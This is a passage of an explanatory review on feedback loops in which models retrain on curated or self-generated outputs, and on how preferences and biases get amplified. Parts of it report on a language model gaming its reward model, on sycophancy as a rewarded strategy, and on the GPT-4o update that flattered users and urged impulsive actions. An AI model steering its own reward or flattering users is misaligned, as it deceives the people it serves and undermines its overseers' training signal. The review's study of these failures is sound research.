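Their correction, foresighted policy optimisation, puts an approximation of it back by adding a multiple of

−[r(y) − U(y)] · s(y)

to the score of each answer, where s(y) measures how strongly a training step on y would change its own score. An answer that the reward model scores too highly loses points, and one that it scores too low gains them.

This requires knowing U, which the reward model was supposed to estimate. They therefore also propose a "lookahead" version that uses the last two versions of the reward model. If retraining has just lowered an answer's score, the earlier score was probably too high, and the method assumes the new score may still be too high.

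The general claim that foresight leads to better alignment is less secure than the correction. A language model that anticipated its effect on the reward model could also benefit from teaching the reward model to inflate its scores. Gauthier and colleagues write that the exact steering term gives a bonus to outputs that push the reward model towards overestimating them. Elsewhere they describe sycophancy as an optimal strategy for a language model that can steer its reward model this way. The approximation avoids the problem by assuming that training on an answer moves its score towards the truth.

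### When the errors reinforce themselves

In the controlled simulations, outputs are points in space, and true value peaks at one point. One simulation uses a linear reward model, which can't represent a peak however much data it receives. With standard training, the outputs moved in directions unrelated to true value, and the reward model's score rose while the true value fell.

Another simulation used a small neural network as the reward model and ran for 4,000 rounds. Each round added five outputs to the reward model's training data, which held only the latest 50. Standard training approached the best point and then drifted away, while the corrected version reached it.

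Gauthier and colleagues then varied the set-up of standard training, with five runs per setting. When the reward model had two layers of 256 units instead of 32, the collapse largely disappeared. Keeping the latest 500 outputs did not reliably prevent it, but keeping all of them (20,000 by the end) brought the loop close to the best point. In this simulation at least, using a larger reward model or keeping all outputs removed most of the problem without foresight. A reward model that retains its earlier corrections makes it harder for the language model to return to an old error.

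### The experiment with Llama

The language-model experiment began with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model from Meta with about a billion parameters, and ran for 500 rounds. In each round:

1. The current language model wrote eight answers to one prompt, each at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) long.
2. The program chose the answer with the highest score. Standard training used the reward model's score alone, and the other two versions added a correction.
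3. A second program, standing in for human raters, compared this answer with a reference answer, and the reward model learned from the comparison.
4. The language model trained on the chosen answer.

This is close to curation from a pool of eight, except that the reward model always selects the highest-scoring candidate and its scoring changes during retraining. Only the model's final scoring layer could change.

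A separate language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the final versions on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Excluding ties, the version that used the simulated rater's true values beat the standard-training version in 63.2% of comparisons (440 wins, 256 losses and 121 ties), and the lookahead version beat it in 54.6% (242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties). Average accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed near 49% for all three.

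The lookahead result is fragile. Its p-value is 0.029 on a one-sided test but would be about 0.057 on a two-sided test. The experiment also used only one random seed, so neither test accounts for variation between training runs. The method did, however, estimate what it was supposed to. It correctly identified whether the reward model scored an answer too high or too low in 93% of cases, and it changed the choice of answer in 45% of rounds.

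The simulated rater is a larger problem because it was a frozen copy of the original Llama model and scored answers by how predictable their words were to that copy. "True value" in this experiment therefore means resemblance to text the original model would have written. The stronger correction lowers the score of answers that are improbable under the frozen copy, which pulls the language model back towards its starting point. Standard training had no explicit penalty for moving away from that point, so part of the correction's advantage may come from adding one. A comparison with the untrained model, or with standard training under the usual penalty, would help to show how much.

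The published win rates also compare only the finished models, so they show that standard training ended up behind but not whether it deteriorated from round to round, as it did in the simulations. The experiment had only one rater, so no minority preference could disappear. The run by Falahati and colleagues with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety is still closer to a test of competing preferences, though they never retrained the rewards and the two aims are compatible.

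### Models that judge their own answers

A language model can also replace the human rater. In self-rewarding training, the model repeatedly judges its own answers and learns from those judgments. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simple version in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it, so answers the model already tends to give earn higher rewards.

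If each round also penalises movement away from the previous model with a weight of 1, the ideal solution squares the odds between any two answers. A model that starts by giving one answer 60% of the time gives it 69%, 84% and 96% of the time after one, two and three rounds. A fixed reward with the same starting lead would raise that share to only 84% in three rounds. The concentration speeds up because the self-generated reward grows with the model's confidence.

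The loop strengthens the answer the starting model gives most often. This is useful for mathematics problems when that answer is correct. On questions of taste, the loop may strengthen an answer that no rater ever preferred. This kind of judge would also tend to favour short answers, because longer texts have lower probabilities.

Real training may stall before it reaches that end. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that the chosen and rejected answers become more alike over the rounds, so the training signal fades because DPO learns from the contrast between them. The paper proposes keeping rejected answers from the initial model to maintain that contrast. But this also restores the pressure towards the judge's favourites, and it doesn't add a second preference. *DIVE* (2025) instead tries to preserve variety during repeated self-improvement.

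### Political bias without a curator

Some language models drift towards one group's views even though nobody selects their outputs. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The trained model, generation 0, then wrote 1,518 articles, prompted with passages from the originals. The next model trained on those, and so on for ten generations. A classifier labelled the political leaning of each article.

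Only a third of the real articles were right-leaning, but 53.7% of those produced by generation 0 were. This share peaked at 67.6% in generation 6 and then levelled off. Centrist articles stayed at roughly a third throughout, so left-leaning articles must have nearly vanished.

The starting model explains part of this. Before any training on the news articles, GPT-2's output was already 46.8% right-leaning and 47.9% centrist, with hardly any left-leaning articles. Five passes through a balanced dataset didn't undo what it had learned before. In one example, an article about "undocumented immigrants" became one about "illegal immigrants" in generation 0, before the model had trained on any synthetic text.

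The models also generated text deterministically, which probably contributed to the result. Deterministic generation usually means taking the most likely next word each time. If a model gives a right-leaning continuation a 60% chance and a left-leaning one 40%, random sampling reproduces that split on average, but always taking the more likely continuation produces only the right-leaning one. A generation setting can therefore have the same effect as a curator who always picks the most common option.

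Taori and Hashimoto's earlier work, *Data Feedback Loops*, supports this explanation. They found that how much bias is amplified depends closely on whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data, which deterministic outputs generally don't.

The later figures also depend on a classifier trained on real journalism, and by generation 10 the articles were largely incoherent and repetitive. It isn't clear what political leaning such text has, so the rise between generations 0 and 6 is better evidence than the final level.

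Keeping a random tenth of the real articles in each round reduced the right-leaning share at generation 10 to 41.9%, and accumulating all earlier data reduced it to 42.7%. Both figures are below generation 0's 53.7%, so repeated exposure to balanced articles corrected some of GPT-2's original bias. Amplification was therefore not inevitable, even in a loop that drifted strongly to one side without either measure.

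Wang, Wu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that bias can grow even when such measures prevent model collapse. Their main example is a run that started with only centrist articles. With a tenth of the real articles kept, the text stayed coherent, but the centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. However, all the real articles in that run were centrist. A model that copied them perfectly would produce 100%, so the rise brought the output closer to the training data. The result shows that keeping one-sided data keeps the model's output one-sided, as fresh data from a single source does in the theory.

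They also looked for separate causes inside the network. Changes in 3,243 of GPT-2's neurons correlated with changes in bias, and changes in 1,033 neurons correlated with changes in text quality. The two sets shared 389 neurons. Unrelated sets of those sizes would share about 364 by chance, so the overlap gives little sign of a common mechanism. But correlations across retrained models can't show which neurons cause either problem.

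### Groups that lose their place in the data

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) studied chains of image generators and chains of classifiers in which each classifier supplies the labels for the next. They found that the generators eventually converge to the majority and that mistakes accumulate, even when the initial dataset is unbiased. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photos, a chain that combined both effects lost 15% in accuracy and erased the minority group completely.

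In these chains, the majority displaces other groups because it is more common and because each model trains on the previous model's errors as if they were correct, not because anyone prefers it. A group's displacement is therefore not enough to show that somebody's preference has prevailed.

Wyllie and colleagues also model people who leave a service that works badly for them. The proportions of real data from each group then depend on the previous classifier's predictions, so a group that one classifier treats badly supplies different data to the next classifier. In the running example, such departures would lower q and weaken the protection that a minority gets from a fixed share of the selections.

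The remedy they tested is also a form of curation. Their algorithm fills each training batch to represent the combinations of groups and labels, which reduced the unfairness in their simulations. It sets a quota for each group rather than choosing the best output, as a rater would.

Bias in training data can also end up harming every group, including the one it favours. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) trained language models on synthetic data with different proportions of biased examples. Results for minority groups worsened first. With repeated tuning, the bias from the synthetic data grew, and performance eventually fell for the majority group too.

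## Observations of deployed systems and their users

In the experiments, researchers chose the curators and controlled what went into each training set. For commercial models, outsiders must infer this from public datasets, company post-mortems, the models' answers and their users' messages. These sources show that each part of the loop exists. OpenAI, for example, found that a habit favoured by a reward signal had entered a later model's training data.

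### Selected outputs in training sets

*JourneyDB* (2023) introduced a public dataset of 4 million images that Midjourney users had enlarged, each paired with its prompt. In the paper's tests, a program that predicts human preferences rated these images higher than images from Stable Diffusion, a rival generator. The comparison leaves out the pictures that Midjourney users rejected, so it can't show whether the higher scores came from the users' selection, from Midjourney being the better generator, or from both.

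The same researchers generated 3,200 images with each of 22 other models, and 60 annotators removed images that did not match their prompts. That left 45,803 images, or about 65%. In theory, such a pass-or-fail check removes less variety than picking favourites.

A developer who trains on JourneyDB passes the tastes of Midjourney's users to a different model, but neither model is retrained on its own output. Compiling LAION-Aesthetics with a single reward model is likewise only one round of curation. Ferbach and colleagues also cite evidence that LAION-5B, a much larger collection gathered from the web, already contains generated images.

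The best evidence for language models comes from a developer, OpenAI. It writes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it fine-tunes its chat models on ideal responses "written by humans or existing models" before it applies reinforcement learning, so it deliberately includes model outputs in the training data. OpenAI doesn't say what share of these responses come from models, or how it decides which responses are ideal.

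### Synthetic text on the web

Generated text can also enter a training set by accident when a developer gathers pages from the web. The largest recent study of how much web text is AI-written is Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026). According to ChannelNews' *One In Three New Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Writing*, Pew ran the detector Open Pangram on about 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Graphite, a search-engine ranking firm, used the same archive but counted only articles and list-style articles. Its sample was 55,400 pages, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), and its latest estimate of the AI-written share is 49.9%, according to Search Engine Journal.

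| Study | Pages counted | Share flagged as AI-written | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, July 2026 | All pages in a random sample of 10,000 | 10% | About 1% |
| Pew, July 2026 | Pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 | 35% | About 1% |
| Graphite, early 2026 | Newly published articles | 49.9% | 1.4% to 1.8% |

The three shares are compatible because they describe different sets of pages. Most of the web is older than ChatGPT, and articles are probably easier to automate than many other kinds of page. Pew and Graphite also define "AI-written" differently. Pew includes pages that a person wrote and an AI substantially edited, while Graphite counts articles that are primarily AI-generated.

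To estimate false positives, researchers run the detectors on pages from before ChatGPT, when nearly all text was human. Pew Research Center found that Open Pangram flagged about 1% of these pages, and Graphite found rates between 1.4% and 1.8% for its three detectors. Graphite's first study used a single detector with a rate of 4.2%, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* reports that switching to three detectors lowered Graphite's estimated share of AI articles by only 3.3 percentage points. Errors of this size can't account for shares of 35% or 50%. But this test works only if people still write as they did in 2021. If they have picked up phrases from chatbots, the detectors may now flag more human text than before.

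Growth in the AI-generated share has also stalled, at least among articles. Graphite's estimate reached 35.9% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two, and Axios reports that it has stayed near half since early 2025. In a random crawl, about 90% of pages would still contain no detectable AI text. Pew Research Center flagged around 10% of .com pages in 2026 but only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages, which is barely above the detector's error rate.

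None of these figures measures the share of synthetic text in a training set, because developers filter and weight what they collect. The figures also don't show whose preferences shaped the text. A publisher who posts hundreds of generated articles may be selecting for search traffic, or barely selecting at all. Graphite reports that AI-generated articles largely do not appear in Google and ChatGPT, so a developer who collects pages that rank well in search may get fewer of them than a random crawl would.

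### How a feedback signal gained weight in GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

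OpenAI trains its chat models on several weighted reward signals. A GPT‑4o update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company writes that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the shift. It had said earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

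A modest change in weights could reverse which answer training favours. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a frank answer 2 points above a flattering one, while thumbs data scores the flattering answer 3 points above the frank one. Training pushes towards whichever answer has the higher weighted average. The frank answer leads by 0.5 points when the primary signal has 70% of the weight, but the flattering answer leads by 0.5 when the weights are equal.

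OpenAI's usual checks didn't stop the release. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive signals from users. User preference tests are badly suited to detecting a model that has learned to please users.

The sycophancy episode at OpenAI is good evidence that a preference signal can gain too much influence within one update, but it isn't evidence of recursive retraining. OpenAI doesn't report that the sycophantic answers became training data for a later model, and it withdrew the update within days. OpenAI describes post-training in general terms as starting from a pre-trained base model, so a bias in one update would have to reach the next through the data or the reward signals.

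OpenAI describes a conflict between what users like at the time and what serves them over a longer period, and the same person can want both. It doesn't say who pressed the feedback buttons or whether different groups pressed them differently, so it isn't clear that one group's preferences won out over another's.

### A rewarded habit in later training data

A year later, OpenAI described a habit that did pass from one model to another. Its models had started mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures. The Deep Feed (2026) dates the first internal reports to November 2025, when mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1.

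The cause was a reward signal for "Nerdy", an optional personality with a playful style. OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned the creatures with outputs that didn't, and found that this signal scored the ones with creatures higher. In GPT-5.4, the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of traffic and 66.7% of all goblin mentions, according to The Deep Feed. Its rate of goblin mentions was therefore about 78 times that of all other traffic.

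OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes the resulting loop. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins or other creatures. The creatures then became more common in the outputs the model generated during training, and OpenAI used some of those outputs for supervised fine-tuning, which made the model still more likely to mention them. When the company searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, a later model, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

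This is recursive retraining in a commercial product, with a scoring program as the curator. It amplified a preference that nobody had intended, as did the CIFAR-10 run in which a reward for clear images favoured certain classes. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that the habit spread beyond the personality the reward was meant for, which suggests that separating users by personality doesn't keep their preferences apart.

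OpenAI interrupted the loop before it ran to its end. It retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, after which creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell, and it also removed the reward signal. The published figures track how often a few words appeared. They don't show that mentions of goblins displaced another style that users wanted, so they are evidence of amplification but not of dominance. An odd word is also much easier to notice than, for example, the gradual loss of one political outlook.

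### Sameness across models

If retraining were making one preference dominant, commercial models might give increasingly similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 language models on 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, and reported detailed results for 25. Each model answered each request 50 times. They converted the answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measured the cosine similarity between pairs of embeddings, which is 1 when both point in the same direction.

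When one model answered the same request several times, the average similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Answers from DeepSeek-V3 and a version of GPT-4o, which come from companies in different countries, had an average similarity of 0.81 and sometimes contained the same phrases. Two models wrote an identical motto for a social media page, but both belong to the Qwen family, so shared training is an obvious explanation.

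In the best-known example, models are asked for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues report two visible clusters of answers, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and used a language model to label what each answer compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of answers and weavers in 13.6%, with many rarer comparisons. In answers from 43 of the original models, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%.

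The correction makes the responses to this request look more concentrated, since one metaphor leads by a wide margin. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried. The river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so the models may be reproducing how people write. Neither team has a reliable human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers but discarded it because they suspected most of the answers came from language models.

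Schaeffer and colleagues also challenge the similarity scale. Jiang and colleagues had compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of about 0.11. But any two sensible answers to one request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. Among pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remains after this adjustment.

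Rewording a request can also recover some of the variety that a model's default answers hide, which would be harder if the model had collapsed. Asking a model to write a metaphor as a poet known for startling imagery lowered the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers. However, the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and more answers became impossible to classify. These results don't establish how much variety rewording can recover.

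### Why different models might agree

Similar answers at one point in time don't show how the models became similar. Jiang and colleagues don't identify the cause, but they list several possible ones, including pretraining data, alignment and contamination with synthetic data.

Shared pretraining data could produce much of the effect without any retraining loop. If river metaphors dominate human writing about time, models trained on the same web pages will favour them. Comparing models before and after preference training, or successive versions from one developer, would help separate the two causes.

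Models could also become similar through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. Distillation across companies would be a form of recursive retraining, and could carry the tastes of one company's raters into a competitor's product. But two models can also share phrases because both learned from a third, and outsiders can't distinguish these cases without records of the training data.

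Companies may also give their raters similar guidelines. If every developer asks for polite, balanced and well-organised answers, preference training will push all their models the same way, even if no model trains on another's output. One preference would then be widespread because many curators shared it from the start. This would matter to people with different tastes, but it would be evidence about preference training in general rather than recursion.

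Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 comparisons for each of 500 pairs, and people often disagreed about which answer was better. Reward models matched the average human rating less closely when answers were of similar quality or raters disagreed. Part of this drop is a statistical artefact, because correlations tend to fall when the items compared have nearly equal scores. Even so, a reward model that consistently ranks one of two equally good answers higher would eventually eliminate the other in a closed loop.

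### Users' messages after version changes

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, looked for a loop that runs through people. A model learns its users' beliefs and repeats them. The users treat the answers as independent confirmation, and the next model learns from the users' strengthened beliefs. In their mathematical version, each of N − 1 users discounts the model's stated confidence by a factor λ₂, and the model discounts each user's by λ₁. The group almost surely locks in a false belief if

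(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, trust factors just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust may shrink as groups grow, so a large group doesn't guarantee lock-in. They also used GPT-4.1-Nano to simulate 100 people, whose opinions on four topics converged towards an extreme. But the same model played every person, and its instructions specified how much to trust the authority, so the simulation illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how real people behave.

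One study draws its observational evidence from WildChat, a record of how 167,062 people used a website offering access to ChatGPT models over about a year. Concepts extracted from the users' messages were arranged in a tree, with specific concepts as leaves and broad ones near the top. The study's diversity score runs from 0, if all concepts are identical, to 1, if all are unrelated. The main analysis covers the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

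Over the whole period, the diversity of these concepts fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qiu and colleagues also looked for abrupt changes in the trend when the website switched to a new model version. On the main measure, they found a downward change at all three switches they could study. The result for the last GPT-3.5 switch was less robust, since only two of six measures showed a significant drop and another showed a near-significant rise.

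Another analysis tracked the most active 1% of users and controlled for differences between them. All six measures suggested lower diversity after version changes, and two of the results were statistically significant. The analysis is relevant to long-term effects because it follows the same people through repeated use.

The timing makes a slow change in the user population a less likely explanation, and shared pretraining data alone wouldn't produce a change on a particular date. But a new version differs from the old one in many ways. If its developer had adopted stricter guidelines for political questions, for example, users might have stopped asking some of them. The analysis links the drop to the switch but can't establish that training on users' earlier messages caused it. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

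A decline in the variety of topics also wouldn't mean that one preference had become dominant. People may bring fewer political questions to a chatbot while still holding the same opinions, and the diversity score doesn't show which side's views became rarer.

### Effects on writing and opinions

Experiments give clearer evidence that AI output changes what people write. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o mini. Essays by people who used it heavily were 68.9% more likely to stay neutral than essays by the control group. The heavy users also found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, yet were about as satisfied with them.

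The participants chose how much to use the model, so the comparison between heavy users and the control group isn't fully randomised. People without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let the model write for them. Only 27 of the 55 became heavy users. The other 28 used the model lightly or refused to let it write for them, and their essays resembled those of the control group. Each participant wrote just one essay, so the trial didn't measure lasting changes in opinion or the effect of repeated use.

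A second test avoids self-selection. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, and had three language models revise them using feedback from human experts. The students' own revisions had made small changes in various directions, while the models made larger changes in a common direction, even when asked only to correct grammar. In one example, a grammar edit turned doubts about whether America was ready for such cars into a case for introducing them efficiently.

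The effect also appears in professional writing. A detector flagged 21% of the 75,000 peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, as AI-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues compared about 9,000 papers that each had one human and one AI-generated review. Scores in the AI-generated reviews were about a point higher on average, and these reviews put less emphasis on the clarity and significance of the research. Comparing reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers, but not for differences between reviewers who use AI and those who don't.

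AI models can change users' opinions as well as their texts. Wei and colleagues cite experiments in which people who wrote with a biased AI assistant changed their own views on the topic. Qiu and colleagues cite Jakesch and colleagues (2023) as showing that models influence opinions during joint writing. Such experiments support one step in the model of drifting preferences, that each round of exposure moves users' tastes. To test whether the shifts accumulate, researchers would have to measure the same people repeatedly, ideally while the model retrains on what they write.

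Altered writing matters for the retraining loop even if opinions stay the same. An essay that a person drafted and a model revised may enter the next training set as human data, with some of the model's preferences in it.

### What interrupts the loop

Commercial retraining loops take in data from outside the loop. People still add new writing to the web, and OpenAI's fine-tuning examples include human-written responses. In theory, a constant share of fresh data keeps every style it contains from disappearing, though the minimum share guaranteed to each style may be small.

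Developers also change the reward. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, each with new post-training. After the sycophancy episode, it said it would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release. The proof that one fixed preference comes to dominate doesn't apply when the developer keeps revising the reward.

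However, these revisions don't necessarily protect minority preferences. When OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update, it overrode a signal from users with its own judgment of what was good for them. Most people would probably agree with that decision, but it moved control over curation from users to the company. If a company always revises its rewards towards the same written guidelines, its preference could still prevail in the long run.

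Personalisation could preserve different tastes. OpenAI wrote that a single default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users, and it promised a choice of several. The goblin case shows that this remedy is weak when all the personalities share one underlying model. Personalisation is more secure if each user's settings are applied only when the model answers and never affect its training.

Competition between developers can also keep one preference from dominating, because users who dislike one model can switch to another. Different developers also produce models with different habits. In the metaphor test by Schaeffer and colleagues, 132 of 750 answers offered several metaphors to choose from, and most of these came from five of the 15 models. But the similarities between companies' models suggest that competition may preserve less variety than one would expect from the number of products.

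### Data that would reveal dominance

To show that one preference was becoming dominant in a deployed system, researchers would need several kinds of data about the same sequence of models:

- answers from successive versions to a fixed set of requests, grouped by content or style
- ratings of those answers by groups of people with known and differing preferences
- the source of each version's training data, including the share of earlier model outputs and who or what selected them
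- the weights of the reward signals, and any changes that the developer made to them

If the share of answers that one group prefers fell, and that group's ratings fell too, this would establish that the system was serving the group less well. The training records would help show whether curation was the cause. The best test would be to train two versions over several rounds, identical except that only one is trained on the selected outputs.

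Public sources provide only part of the evidence needed to answer this question. *Artificial Hivemind* includes many ratings per answer, but only from one point in time. WildChat follows users through version changes, but without access to the training data. OpenAI's goblin investigation comes closest because it connects a reward, the reused outputs and a later model, but it concerns a verbal habit and has no ratings from groups with different tastes. None of these sources reports how many selections each group made, which is the quantity the theory of coexistence depends on most.

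Qiu and colleagues argue that companies with their own chatbots are best placed to run long-term randomised experiments. They also suggest that researchers outside these companies could use a browser extension to alter a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen users. Such an experiment could measure how repeated exposure changes people's messages and opinions, but tracing those changes into the next model would still require the developer's training records.
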